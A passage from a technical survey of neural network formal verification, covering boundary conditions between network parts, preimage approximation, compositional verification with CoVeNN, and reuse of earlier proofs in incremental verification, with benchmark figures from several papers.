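Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a collision-avoidance network from the ACAS Xu family, with six layers of 50 ReLUs. The best case was a property that required the advice "clear of conflict" for a region of inputs. Reluplex needed about 31 minutes to prove it directly. Using a pattern at the fifth layer reduced this to 7 minutes, 2 for the earlier part of the proof and 5 for the later part. But the pattern first had to be strengthened until it fixed 48 of that layer's 50 neurons, which made it far from the hoped-for short description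 of a concept.

For two other properties, no single pattern covered all the inputs. The best one covered 5,276 of 7,618 sampled inputs for the first property and 256 of 441 for the second. Gopinath and colleagues instead used the activation patterns of earlier layers to divide the inputs into pieces, then proved the desired output for each piece in parallel. Checking the first property directly had exceeded a 12-hour limit, but the longest parallel job took 2 hours 10 minutes. For the second, a direct proof took 5 hours and the longest job took an hour and a half. These times compare one parallel job with a full direct run, so they do not show how much total computation the method saved. Each proof also went all the way to the output, so none used a boundary condition in the original sense.

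Activation patterns are more useful for verifying classifiers than for proving numerical bounds. A pattern may be enough to show that one output exceeds another, because multiplying all the values by the same positive number often doesn't change which output is larger. But a pattern does not limit how large an active neuron's value can be, as the |x − y| example shows.

The boundary between a network and the system around it can be easier to describe. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) consider a vehicle in which a network classifies traffic lights and a separate controller brakes. The condition at the boundary is that the network labels a red light "red". To support such guarantees, they group known inputs into regions and verify that the network gives a consistent label throughout each region. They report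 proofs for 177 regions for ACAS Xu, of which 125 rule out every wrong label and 52 rule out only particular ones. The guarantee does not apply outside these regions, so they propose a monitor that detects such inputs while the vehicle is running and triggers a safe response.

Hidden layers have no labels agreed on in advance. The KIT proposal calls writing specifications for them by hand "nearly impossible" and suggests learning candidates from sampled activations, as Gopinath and colleagues did. A verifier still has to prove these candidates.

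### Working backwards from the output

One can compute the condition instead of guessing it, by taking the preimage N2⁻¹(G) of the acceptable outputs G. Computing this preimage exactly is #P-hard, as is counting linear regions, so recent methods approximate it.

Only an underapproximation of the preimage of the safe outputs, a set that lies entirely inside that preimage, can serve directly as a boundary condition. An overapproximation may include values that lead to bad outputs. However, an overapproximation of the preimage of the bad outputs is useful, because any value outside it must be safe.

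Linear bounds produce both kinds of approximation. Suppose an output x is acceptable when g(x) ≥ 0. If a linear function L satisfies L(x) ≤ g(x) for every x, the set where L(x) ≥ 0 contains only acceptable outputs, so it is an underapproximation. If a linear function U satisfies U(x) ≥ g(x) for every x, the set where U(x) ≥ 0 contains all acceptable outputs, so it is an overapproximation.

For example, the inputs in the unit square where |x − y| ≥ 1/2 form two triangles in opposite corners. Since |x − y| is at least x − y, the inputs with x − y ≥ 1/2 form a valid underapproximation, but this covers only one of the triangles. The linear upper bound on |x − y| is 1 everywhere, so the overapproximation is the whole square. Splitting the square at x = y makes both approximations exact, and the underapproximation becomes the union of the two triangles.

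*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) automates this process. It bounds the network, splits the inputs where the approximation is poor, and returns a union of disjoint polyhedra. If stopped at any time, it still gives a valid approximation. For a small network that assigns vehicles to parking lots, an exact method needed 13 polyhedra and about 53 minutes on average. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polyhedra in about a second. For a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, it covered 90.8% with 15 polyhedra in 11 seconds, while the exact method needed 131 polyhedra and 106 minutes.

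The approximation can still grow quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 100 neurons, using polyhedra to cover the altered images that it was guaranteed to classify correctly. When each pixel could change by up to 0.06, two polyhedra covered all of these images. Covering 75% took 40 polyhedra for changes of up to 0.07, 290 for 0.08 and 563 for 0.09. When an attacker could arbitrarily change a patch of pixels at the centre of the image, one polyhedron covered everything for a 3 × 3 patch, but 678 covered only 43% for a 4 × 4 patch.

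*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) improves the method's bounds and its choice of splits. The new version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster on control tasks and can handle convolutional networks. It splits on ReLUs because splitting on individual inputs scales poorly to images. Input splitting would also scale poorly if one used the method to compute a boundary condition at a hidden layer with hundreds of neurons.

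The percentage of the preimage covered can also be a misleading measure for that purpose. A condition has to contain the whole image N1(A), which may occupy only a tiny part of the preimage. A condition that covers 99% of the preimage is therefore useless if it leaves out any value in N1(A), even though a different one covering 1% may be enough. A method that uses no information about N1 may do most of its computation on values that never occur.

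Some methods accept a small risk of error in exchange for simpler descriptions. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) uses randomised decision trees to suggest boxes, then tests random points in each one. If at least ln δ / ln R points all give acceptable outputs, then with confidence 1 − δ at least a fraction R of the box is acceptable. For 99% of the box and 99.9% confidence, this takes 688 points. This helps find risky regions, but it cannot replace a boundary condition in a sound proof, because the values that N1 produces might lie in the remaining 1%. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses similar approximate methods to guide the training of networks that serve as safety certificates.

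One can also choose a model whose preimages are simple by design. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (Hess and Feuerriegel, 2026) builds a predictor as the minimum of Q functions, each increasing with a weighted distance from its own centre. The inputs whose output is at most a given value form a union of at most Q ellipsoids. With enough components, such a predictor can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed set of inputs. If it were the later part of a larger model, it would give an exact boundary condition for any upper limit on the output, although a useful approximation might need many ellipsoids. The approach does not help with an existing ReLU network.

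Verifiers can also use the precondition and the postcondition together. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes ranges for hidden neurons that need to hold only for inputs leading to bad outputs. These ranges can be much tighter than ranges for all inputs, and if they contradict each other, no bad output exists. Tightening the ranges in one layer can help tighten those in earlier and later layers, so the paper's algorithm, INVPROP, goes through the network repeatedly. On one control problem, repetition made the hidden ranges about a hundred times tighter and the final approximation about ten thousand times smaller. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

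Koller and colleagues do something similar with zonotopes. The input and output zonotopes share factors, so restricting the outputs to bad ones also restricts the inputs. For max(x, y) on the unit square, the output zonotope is (x + y)/2 + e, with e at most 1/2. An output above 1 therefore requires x + y > 1, which rules out half the square. Repeating the step rules out nothing more, because x − y still ranges from −1 to 1 in the remaining half and the bound on e stays the same. The verifier still has to split the inputs at x = y.

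## Proving a property of a deep network one block of layers at a time

A box cannot even prove that |x − y| is at most 1 when the network is cut after its ReLUs. But boxes take little computation, and a verifier can compute one at any layer. CoVeNN, which Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) describe in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, uses boxes as its only boundary conditions. It cuts a deep network into two or three blocks of layers, finds a box at each cut, and verifies the blocks one at a time with an ordinary verifier. The results give some idea of how often the third premise holds in practice, at least for boxes, the simplest kind of condition.

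Deep networks are cut into blocks because verifying them whole can take too much memory. Leading verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have much less memory than a computer's main processor can use. Duong and colleagues tested two of them, α,β-CROWN and their group's own NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report took second place in the 2024 verification competition. The test networks were ResNet image classifiers of increasing depth, built from residual blocks with three convolutional layers each. Both verifiers could handle nine blocks, but with twelve they ran out of memory on a 24 GB GPU.

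### Choosing the cuts

CoVeNN chooses the number of blocks and the places to cut automatically, using four preferences:

1. Cut at the input of a layer, so that each block has a shape that existing verifiers support.
2. Cut where few values cross, because the boundary condition has to describe each of them.
3. Cut late in the network, which is meant to reduce the imprecision in the boundary condition.
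4. Make each block as large as the verifier can handle, so that there are few blocks.

If the whole network fits, CoVeNN treats it as one block and runs the verifier on it. In a ResNet, a cut through the middle of a residual block must carry the values on both paths, so the second preference favours cuts between residual blocks.

All four concern size, shape and precision. None of them depends on what the neurons at the boundary represent.

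### Finding a box that is both true and tight

CoVeNN starts with a coarse pass. The verifier takes the precondition, computes a range for every output of the first block, and passes these ranges to the second block as its precondition. It repeats this for each remaining block. If the final ranges already imply the postcondition, the proof is complete.

Otherwise CoVeNN tries to tighten the ranges. For each block except the last, it searches for inputs that make each output as small or as large as possible, using gradients as one would in training. The smallest and largest values found form a sampled range. This range is usually too narrow, because the search can miss extreme values, while the coarse range is usually too wide. CoVeNN therefore proposes a candidate between them. If S is the sampled lower bound and C the coarse one, the candidate is

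S − F · (S − C),

where F is a fixed fraction, such as 1/3. The upper bound works the same way. To save time, CoVeNN proposes candidates only for a limited number of neurons, those with the widest ranges, and leaves the others as they are.

The verifier then has to prove the candidates. Suppose one of them is that a neuron's value Y is at least a. The verifier looks for a lower bound on Y − a. If the bound is zero or more, the candidate holds. If the verifier can show only that Y − a ≥ −d, the candidate is not proved, but Y is still at least a − d. CoVeNN then uses this looser bound, which can still be tighter than the coarse range.

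The tightened ranges become the precondition of the next block. At the last block, the verifier checks the postcondition itself. If the check fails, CoVeNN starts another round from the improved ranges, and it gives up after four rounds.

### The example from the paper

Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes inputs x1 between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1. The property is that its first output is always larger than its second. One cut divides the network into N1 and N2, and two values, n21 and n22, cross the boundary:

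| Box | n21 | n22 | Proved for N1? | Sufficient for N2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | Yes | No |
| Sampled | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 | No, some inputs lead outside it | Yes |
| Candidate | −3 to 3 | −5 to 5 | No | Yes |
| Loosened | −4 to 4 | −7 to 7 | Yes | Yes |

The coarse box is valid but too large for the second half of the proof. The verifier cannot prove the candidate box, but it proves bounds that are looser by 1 for n21 and by 2 for n22. Loosening the candidate by these amounts gives the box in the last row, which works for both halves. The sampled and candidate boxes lie inside the loosened one, so they would also be sufficient for N2, but they cannot be used without a proof for N1.

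The numbers are only an illustration. The algorithm places the candidate the same fraction of the way from the sampled bound to the coarse one for every neuron, but here that fraction is a third for n21 and a sixth for n22.

Any valid box must contain the sampled box, because N1 produces the values at the sampled box's edges. So if some point in the sampled box leads N2 to a bad output, no box at this cut can prove the property. The algorithm does not include this test, though it would help distinguish a condition that needs more rounds from one that has the wrong shape.

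### Why the answer is "proved" or "unknown"

The two-step proof for a single boundary condition extends to any number of cuts. The box at each cut is the guarantee for the block before it and the assumption for the block after it. Sampling is used only to choose which bounds to try, so a misleading sample may waste time but cannot make the proof wrong.

The argument depends on the underlying verifier being sound, and an error in any block would invalidate the whole chain. Such errors do occur. According to NeuralSAT's documentation, some of its results in the 2023 competition were unsound because of bugs that its developers have since fixed.

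On its own, NeuralSAT can also disprove a property by giving a counterexample, but CoVeNN cannot. When verification of the last block fails, the verifier may have found a point in the box that leads to a bad output, but N1 may never produce that point. In the example, the coarse box contains such points although the property is true. With transition systems, one can check a suspicious sequence by replaying it on the other component. For a network, one would have to check whether any permitted input leads to that exact point, which is another verification problem. Duong and colleagues suggest that counterexamples could show which ranges need tightening, but leave their use to future work.

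CoVeNN can also fail to prove a true property, because the verifier may run out of time or rounds, or there may be no sufficient box at the chosen cut.

### Results on 140 robustness properties

The evaluation used seven networks with 20 properties each, a time limit of one hour per property and the same 24 GB GPU. All the networks process CIFAR-10 images, which are small colour photographs. Four are ResNets with 6 to 36 residual blocks, and the property is local robustness of the label. The other three are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from that list. Their property is that small changes to the input keep every reconstructed pixel within a fixed distance of the original.

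These are the numbers of properties proved with NeuralSAT, both alone and inside CoVeNN. The last column shows how many properties no tool or configuration in the study could settle:

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Blocks after cutting | NeuralSAT alone | CoVeNN, coarse pass only | CoVeNN with refinement | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-Base | 20 | 43,000 | 1–2 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 0 |
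| VAE-Wide | 20 | 86,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| VAE-Deep | 28 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet6 | 20 | 283,000 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| ResNet12 | 38 | 627,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| ResNet18 | 56 | 700,000 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| ResNet36 | 110 | 1,032,000 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Total | | | | 14 | 45 | 95 | 42 |

Duong and colleagues repeat the three main totals, 14, 45 and 95, in their conference slides. The results for individual networks and for α,β-CROWN come from the version they submitted for review.

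α,β-CROWN proved 11 properties alone and 59 inside CoVeNN. On the ResNets it did almost as well as NeuralSAT. The difference arose on the two shallower VAEs, where it proved only four properties inside CoVeNN. Duong and colleagues attribute this partly to a type of layer in the VAEs, the transposed convolution, that several of α,β-CROWN's optimisations do not support. They also did not tune the tool as its developers do for competitions, so the comparison between the two verifiers is not a fair one. The improvement over each verifier alone is clear in both cases.

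CoVeNN proves nearly seven times as many properties as existing verifiers, but this ratio depends as much on the choice of networks as on the method. Duong and colleagues looked for problems that current tools could not solve, and enlarged the networks until those tools failed. The ratio would have been closer to 1 if the set had included more small networks, and would not have been finite if it had included only large ones, because the existing verifiers would have proved nothing.

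They also searched for good settings on the same 140 properties. Proposing candidates for only 64 neurons at a time reduced the total to 83, because each round then tightened too little. With 256 neurons, the total was 91 or 92, because proving so many candidates used up the hour. The fraction F mattered much less, and changing it from 1/3 to 1/2 changed the total by one.

### Memory or easier reasoning?

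Cutting the network into blocks could keep the verifier within its memory limit, or it could make the property easier to prove by replacing one large search with several small ones. Nearly all the evidence here concerns memory.

Cutting alone produced 31 of the 81 additional proofs, and all 31 were on the three ResNets that NeuralSAT could not fit into memory. The coarse pass was enough to prove these properties, so they needed no difficult reasoning once the network fit. All 13 proofs on ResNet36 came from cutting alone.

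The other 50 needed refinement, 41 of them on VAEs and nine on ResNet18. But refinement partly recovers precision that was lost by using boxes. NeuralSAT might have proved many of these properties directly on a GPU with more memory, but nobody has reported trying this.

CoVeNN had no advantage where NeuralSAT fit into memory. In a separate test with ten properties per network, both tools proved six properties on the network with three residual blocks, five on the one with six blocks, and nine on the one with nine. On the networks with 12, 18 and 36 blocks, NeuralSAT ran out of memory on every property, while CoVeNN proved seven, eight and six, respectively. The equal results on the smaller networks are not strong evidence that cutting fails to make reasoning easier, because CoVeNN does not cut networks that fit in memory, such as ResNet6. Separating this effect from the memory savings would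 require forcing a cut in a network that the verifier can already handle.

Duong and colleagues tried the two verifiers on a CPU with 128 GB of memory, using the problems that had exhausted the GPU's memory. In every run, either the operating system stopped the verifier or a single pass of computing bounds took more than half an hour. Extra memory therefore helps little if the computation becomes much slower, but these runs do not show how the verifiers would perform on a larger GPU.

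Verifying these networks fills 24 GB, although ResNet36 has only 706,000 parameters, which take up about 3 MB. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Sergei Vorobyov and Eugene Ilyushin attribute the memory use to the slopes that α,β-CROWN adjusts for each ReLU to tighten its linear bounds. It stores separate slopes for each quantity it bounds and each subproblem it works on. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took up 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB.

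This fits how the networks were cut, since the blocks of the three larger ResNets average between 310,000 and 350,000 neurons, not much more than the whole of ResNet6. It probably also explains why VAEs with far fewer neurons run out of memory. A classifier with ten classes needs nine comparisons between outputs, while a reconstructed image has 3,072 pixel values, each needing an upper and a lower bound.

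### What the cut costs in precision

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN begins with a bound on the output and rewrites it in terms of the neurons one layer earlier, then the layer before that, until the bound depends only on the input. This preserves the relations between neurons, but it requires data about every layer. CoVeNN stops the rewriting at the cut, which saves memory because the verifier no longer needs the earlier layers. It also loses precision, because the verifier can't account for two boundary values depending on the same inputs.

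Vorobyov and Ilyushin looked for ways to save memory without stopping at a cut. Assigning consecutive groups of layers to different GPUs, as developers do when training large models, did not suit the backward rewriting, because the GPUs would have to exchange full weight matrices at every step. They tried two other methods on a pair of GPUs:

- Spreading only the stored weights across the GPUs left the bounds identical to the last bit and reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks. It saved nothing during branch and bound, where the slopes dominate.
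- Dividing the computation within layers as well halved peak memory, but required interval arithmetic inside the divided sections. With one section the bounds agreed with the originals, with two they were off by up to about 6, and with three by nearly 800.

The last result shows how quickly the errors from boxes can accumulate. CoVeNN avoids much of this error by using few cuts, computing linear bounds inside each block, and refining the boxes. Its success on the 110-layer network is still somewhat surprising. It probably succeeds because local robustness concerns a small neighbourhood of one image. If few ReLUs switch there and the correct label scores well above the others, even a loose box may exclude every bad output. Larger neighbourhoods, or properties that depend on exact relations between neurons, would be a harder test.

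*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) makes a similar cut and, like CoVeNN, does so to fit a large problem into limited hardware, but the hardware is a different kind, an Ising solver. The solver searches for the best setting of many interacting two-valued variables, called spins, and the hardware has a limited number of them. The method therefore computes a box for the output of the earlier layers by ordinary bound propagation and gives only the later layers to the solver.

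### Where refinement stopped helping

The effect of refinement varied widely between networks. On VAE-Base and VAE-Wide, it tightened 91% and 81% of the boundary neurons and reduced their ranges by 31% and 21% on average. On ResNet36, it tightened only about 1% of the neurons, by 6%. The width of the boundary may be one reason. A VAE has a narrow middle layer that is a natural place to cut, so the neurons selected in each round can be a large share of the total, whereas a ResNet layer has thousands of neurons.

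VAE-Deep does not fit this explanation. It also has a narrow middle, but refinement tightened fewer than 8% of the neurons and ran until the time limit on 15 of the 20 properties.

On ResNet18, refinement tightened only 6% of the neurons by about 5%, yet this doubled the number of proofs from 9 to 18. On ResNet12 and ResNet36 it added none. Those two networks averaged 0.6 and 0.5 rounds of refinement per property, including the properties that needed none, so the properties left unproved averaged between 1 and 1.5 rounds instead of the full four. They seem to have run out of time first, so these failures do not show that boxes were insufficient.

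CoVeNN might use the hour better if it selected neurons differently. It chooses those with the widest ranges, but a wide range does little harm if the neuron barely affects the later layers, and a slightly loose range on an influential neuron may prevent the proof. Choosing neurons by influence would require information from the later block, which the proposed use of counterexamples would supply.

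Across all tools and settings, 98 of the 140 properties now have proofs, and the other 42 remain undecided. None is known to be false, so CoVeNN's inability to disprove properties did not affect the comparison. That limitation would matter a good deal on benchmarks with many false properties, such as those of the 2026 competition. One could run a separate search for counterexamples on the whole network alongside CoVeNN, because evaluating a network on individual inputs takes far less memory than bounding it.

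CoVeNN's code is part of the NeuralSAT project. A publication list that Duong updated in February 2026 includes two newer papers, on "dual perturbations" and "structural robustness", but no follow-up on compositional verification.

The method also leaves open whether a network has natural parts. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) observes that verification researchers generally take a model as fixed and do not examine whether it can be divided into modules in a way that preserves its meaning. CoVeNN does not need an answer because a range of numbers is a valid condition whatever the neuron represents. Schlüter and colleagues had called for a semantics-aware division, but CoVeNN divides the network according to its layers and the available memory, and its conditions contain no information about the image beyond the ranges.

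## Reusing earlier proofs when the question or the network changes

People often ask a verifier many related questions about the same network, and they often change the network after verifying it. For example, finding the largest ε at which an image keeps its label takes a series of queries. A developer who rounds the weights to fit a network on a small device needs to know whether its properties still hold. Most verifiers start from scratch each time. Incremental verification, as distinct from incremental construction, tries to reuse work from earlier runs. The fourth premise depends on how much of that work stays valid.

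### Storing combinations that cannot occur

When branch and bound closes a subproblem, it has shown that no permitted input gives a bad output while certain ReLUs are on and certain others are off. Elsaleh and colleagues call such a combination of ReLU states a conflict and store it for later queries.

In the |x − y| network, h1 and h2 are never both positive, so "h1 on, h2 on" is a conflict. If a later search fixes h1 as on, the stored conflict forces h2 to be off, which saves a split. (Elsaleh and colleagues count a ReLU whose input is exactly 0 as on. Both ReLUs are then on along the diagonal, but the output there is 0, so the combination is still a conflict for any query in which 0 is an acceptable output.)

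The verifier gives the stored conflicts to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false assignments satisfying a logical formula. At each step of the search, the verifier first computes bounds. If they don't settle the subproblem, the solver checks whether the ReLU states fixed so far are compatible with the conflicts. It may find a contradiction, which closes the subproblem, or work out the states of further ReLUs. It can also combine conflicts. For example, if one conflict rules out "h1 on, h2 on" and another rules out "h1 on, h2 off", then h1 cannot be on.

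### From larger questions to smaller ones

Elsaleh and colleagues prove that a conflict from one query is valid for a second query on the same network if the first query's inputs and bad outputs include all of the second's. This follows because an input that produced the forbidden combination in the second query would also have produced it in the first, where the verifier has already ruled it out.

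Conflicts therefore carry over from larger questions to smaller ones. In the |x − y| network, h2 cannot be on within ε = 0.3 of the input (1, 0), because x is always larger than y there. This remains true if ε shrinks to 0.2. If ε grows to 0.6, the input (0.4, 0.6) turns h2 on, and the conflict no longer holds.

The conflict "h1 on, h2 on" follows from the weights alone, so it holds for every region of inputs. But the rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of conflict, so a verifier that follows it discards both when ε grows.

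*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) draws a similar distinction within a single run. A fact learned in one branch may be used in the others only if it is valid for the whole input domain, and it comes with a certificate that a simple program can check in exact arithmetic. The shared facts can be linear inequalities as well as conflicts. The paper proves that the design is sound and outlines how one might test it.

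### How much time stored conflicts save

Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to Marabou, an established verifier, and tested it on three tasks that generate many related queries:

| Task | Cases | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest robust ε for handwritten digits | 1,000 images | 160 solved, 315.6 s on average | 185 solved, 233.5 s on average |
| Check safety certificates for a spacecraft docking system | 491 queries | 489 solved, 84.1 s on average | 491 solved, 43.9 s on average |
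| Find a small set of pixels that guarantees a traffic sign's label | 70 images | 848.5 pixels on average | 844.2 pixels on average |

Reuse made the first task 1.35 times as fast and the second 1.92 times as fast. The third task had a fixed time and aimed to find as few pixels as possible, and reuse improved the result by about half a percent.

The differences come largely from how the queries are related. In the docking task, the verifier spends up to five seconds on each query. If it runs out of time, it halves the widest input range and tries both halves with a longer limit. Each half lies inside the original region, so everything the verifier learned in the failed attempt still holds. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 queries that needed no halving, but each took less than five seconds, so including them would barely change the speedup.

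The search for the largest ε at which the label is robust tries larger and smaller values, but a query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with a larger ε. If one of those queries proved the label robust, the query at the smaller ε is unnecessary. All useful conflicts therefore come from queries that found a counterexample or ran out of time.

In the traffic-sign task, the verifier tests whether the label stays the same when certain pixels may vary freely. After a successful proof, it frees different pixels, so the new region no longer lies inside the old one. Only 70 of the 1,000 images in the original test set produced reusable conflicts.

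The stored conflicts are also longer than necessary. If the verifier fixes ten ReLUs and then reaches a contradiction between two of them, it stores all ten, so the conflict applies only when the other eight also match. Identifying the two responsible would take extra computation, and Elsaleh and colleagues leave this to future work.

### One certificate for many inputs

A conflict records a failed combination of ReLU states, and those ReLUs may be scattered across the whole network. An older method reuses a proof about one part of the network. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022, first appeared in 2021), Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues choose a box of values at a middle layer, called a template, and prove that the later layers give the right label for every point in it. For each new region of inputs, the verifier computes an overapproximation of the values at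 that layer. If the overapproximation fits inside the template, the proof is complete without analyzing the later layers again.

The verifier proves once that the property holds through the later layers for every value in the template, then reuses that proof for each region that fits inside the template. This is sound for any choice of template, as long as the proof for the later layers is correct. If a region does not fit, the verifier continues through the remaining layers.

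Their main test concerned adversarial patches, small squares in which an attacker can change the pixels arbitrarily. A robustness proof for a 28 × 28 image has to cover all 729 possible positions of a 2 × 2 patch. Fischer and colleagues built the templates from a different kind of change, in which every pixel may vary slightly. Neither kind of change includes the other at the input, because a patch changes only four pixels but can change them completely. Even so, on a seven-layer digit classifier, 94% of the patch regions fitted inside templates at the second and third layers, and the time per image fell from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds.

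Fischer and colleagues suggest two reasons why this works. Overapproximations become looser from layer to layer, so a large one is increasingly likely to contain another. The network may also bring similar images closer together as it moves from individual pixels to features that matter for the label. Only the second would mean the template captures something about what the network has learned.

Placing the template later in the network produces more matches but leaves less work to skip. Adding templates also produces more matches, but they take time to build and check. With four templates, 95% of patches matched, but verification was slower than with none. Across the networks tested, the method was 1.2 to 2 times as fast for patches, and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast for small rotations combined with changes in brightness and contrast. On colour photographs, only about a third of the patch regions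 matched.

The templates in these tests came from the same image as the regions they helped to verify. Fischer and colleagues also built templates from training images and used them on new images. These templates matched up to 65% of the new regions, but the best version reduced the total time only from 292 to 241 seconds.

### Why conflicts do not survive a change of weights

So far the network has stayed fixed. Now change a single constant in the |x − y| network, so that

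h2 = ReLU(y − x + 0.1).

Both ReLUs are now on whenever x − y lies between 0 and 0.1. Changing one bias has made this combination possible, although it was previously impossible for every region of inputs.

Reusing the old conflict could lead to a false proof. Consider inputs for which x − y lies between 0.02 and 0.08, and the property that the output is at most 0.09. In the original network the output is x − y, so the property holds. In the changed network both ReLUs are on for all these inputs, and the output is

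(x − y) + (y − x + 0.1) = 0.1,

which violates the property everywhere. A verifier that still believed the old conflict would skip this case. It would find no permitted inputs in the other three cases and report a proof.

Researchers at POSTECH, a South Korean university, are working on reusing such combinations between similar networks, in a project called *Utilization of UNSAT Configuration for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification*. As the example shows, a verifier can treat an old conflict as a useful guess about a changed network, but it must prove that the conflict still holds before relying on it.

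### Reusing the case splits

The old proof's division into cases still applies when the weights change. Each ReLU is on or off whatever the weights are, so a set of cases that covered every possibility for the old network also covers every possibility for a new one with the same architecture. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes IVAN, a tool that reuses the tree of splits from the old proof but discards the bounds. It then computes new bounds at the leaves and splits further wherever they are too loose.

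The changed bias provides a small example. Suppose the property is that the output is at most 1.2 on the unit square. For the original network, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, so the verifier splits on h1. It finds a maximum of 1 in each case, and the proof takes three bounding calls. For the changed network, IVAN would start with the same two cases. If h1 is on, h1 is at most 1 and h2 is at most 0.1. If h1 is off, only h2 remains, and it is at most 1.1. The output is at most 1.1 in both cases, so two calls are enough.

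Ugare and colleagues derive a formula for the cost. They assume that every bounding call takes the same time and that choosing a split takes very little. If the search starts from a tree with S nodes and ends with one of F nodes, the number of bounding calls is

F − (S − 1)/2.

Every split has two branches, so a tree with S nodes contains (S − 1)/2 splits, and IVAN skips these nodes. A search from scratch starts with a single node, so S = 1 and the amount of work is F.

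Suppose the old tree has 99 nodes: 49 splits and 50 leaves. If the new network needs no further splits, reuse takes 50 calls, while a search from scratch that built the same tree would take 99. Plain reuse can therefore save at most about half the calls when the trees are identical. If ten of the leaves each need one more split, the final tree has 119 nodes and reuse takes 70 calls.

Reuse can also be slower. If a fresh search could verify the new network with a tree of only 19 nodes, starting from the old tree would still take 50 calls.

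### Dropping and reordering splits

To save more than half, IVAN has to start from a better tree than the old one. The old search chose its splits by estimating how much each would help, and the finished tree shows how much each did. The verifier needs a lower bound of at least zero to prove the property. Ugare and colleagues measure a split's value by how much it raised this bound in the branch where it helped less.

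For instance, suppose the bound at a node was −7, and splitting gave −6.5 in one branch and −1 in the other. The value of the split is 0.5. If this is below a chosen threshold, IVAN removes the split. It keeps the subtree under the branch with −6.5, because that bound is closer to the original, and discards the other subtree.

This loses no cases, because the remaining cases no longer constrain the removed ReLU and so cover both of its states. However, they are harder to bound because the verifier has to approximate that ReLU again. If a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the case as usual.

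Removing one split near the root can greatly reduce the number of calls. Suppose the first split in the tree of 99 nodes was nearly useless and each branch below it had 49 nodes. Without that split, the tree has 49 nodes, 25 of which are leaves. If the bounds at these leaves are good enough, verification takes 25 calls instead of the original 99.

IVAN also changes how it chooses further splits, by adding to each ReLU's usual score a measure of how much splitting on it helped, on average, in the old tree. In a small example from Ugare and colleagues with four ReLUs, verifying the changed network from scratch takes nine calls. Reusing the tree takes five, as does starting again with the better order of splits. Combining the two takes three.

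### Results for rounded and random weights

The main tests used quantisation, which rounds each of a network's weights to 16 or 8 bits. IVAN's geometric mean speedup over verification from scratch was 2.4 times on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and 3.8 times on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

Individual queries differed widely from the average. In the most extreme case, a tree of 345 nodes shrank to one with 14 leaves, and the time fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds. Most queries on the same network were easy and gained little, but together they took only about 16 seconds. The total time therefore depends mainly on a few hard queries, which have many splits to reuse.

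Ugare and colleagues also tried changing every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. These are the speedups for the five image classifiers, where a number below 1 means that IVAN was slower than starting from scratch:

| Network | 16-bit, plain reuse | 16-bit, full IVAN | 8-bit, full IVAN | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
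| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.43 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Plain reuse mostly gave speedups below a factor of two, as the formula suggests. The one exception, 2.51, is possible because a fresh search on the new network may choose worse splits and build a larger tree than the old one. In one of the 8-bit tests, plain reuse was slower than starting again, with a speedup of 0.75. Reordering the splits, even without reusing the tree, did better than plain reuse in nine of the ten combinations of network and rounding, so knowing which splits had worked usually helped more than skipping the nodes above them.

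With a 10% change to the weights, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues regard even the 2% change as larger than quantisation or fine-tuning usually causes, so these tests are deliberately harsh. But they did not test fine-tuning, and a network retrained on new data may change less uniformly. The method also requires the two networks to have the same ReLUs, so if a developer adds a layer, the old tree does not cover the new neurons.

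### Searching first where a violation is likely

If the property holds for the new network, the verifier has to close every leaf, so the order in which it checks them makes no difference. A good order can save most of the work when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search. Olive, the tool Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, uses the old tree to choose the order.

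Olive checks deeper leaves first because more of their ReLUs are fixed, so an apparent counterexample there is more likely to be real. Among leaves of equal depth, it starts with those whose old bounds were closest to a violation. In one small example, Olive first checks the leaf with the lowest old bound, 0.5, and immediately finds a counterexample, whereas IVAN needs three calls.

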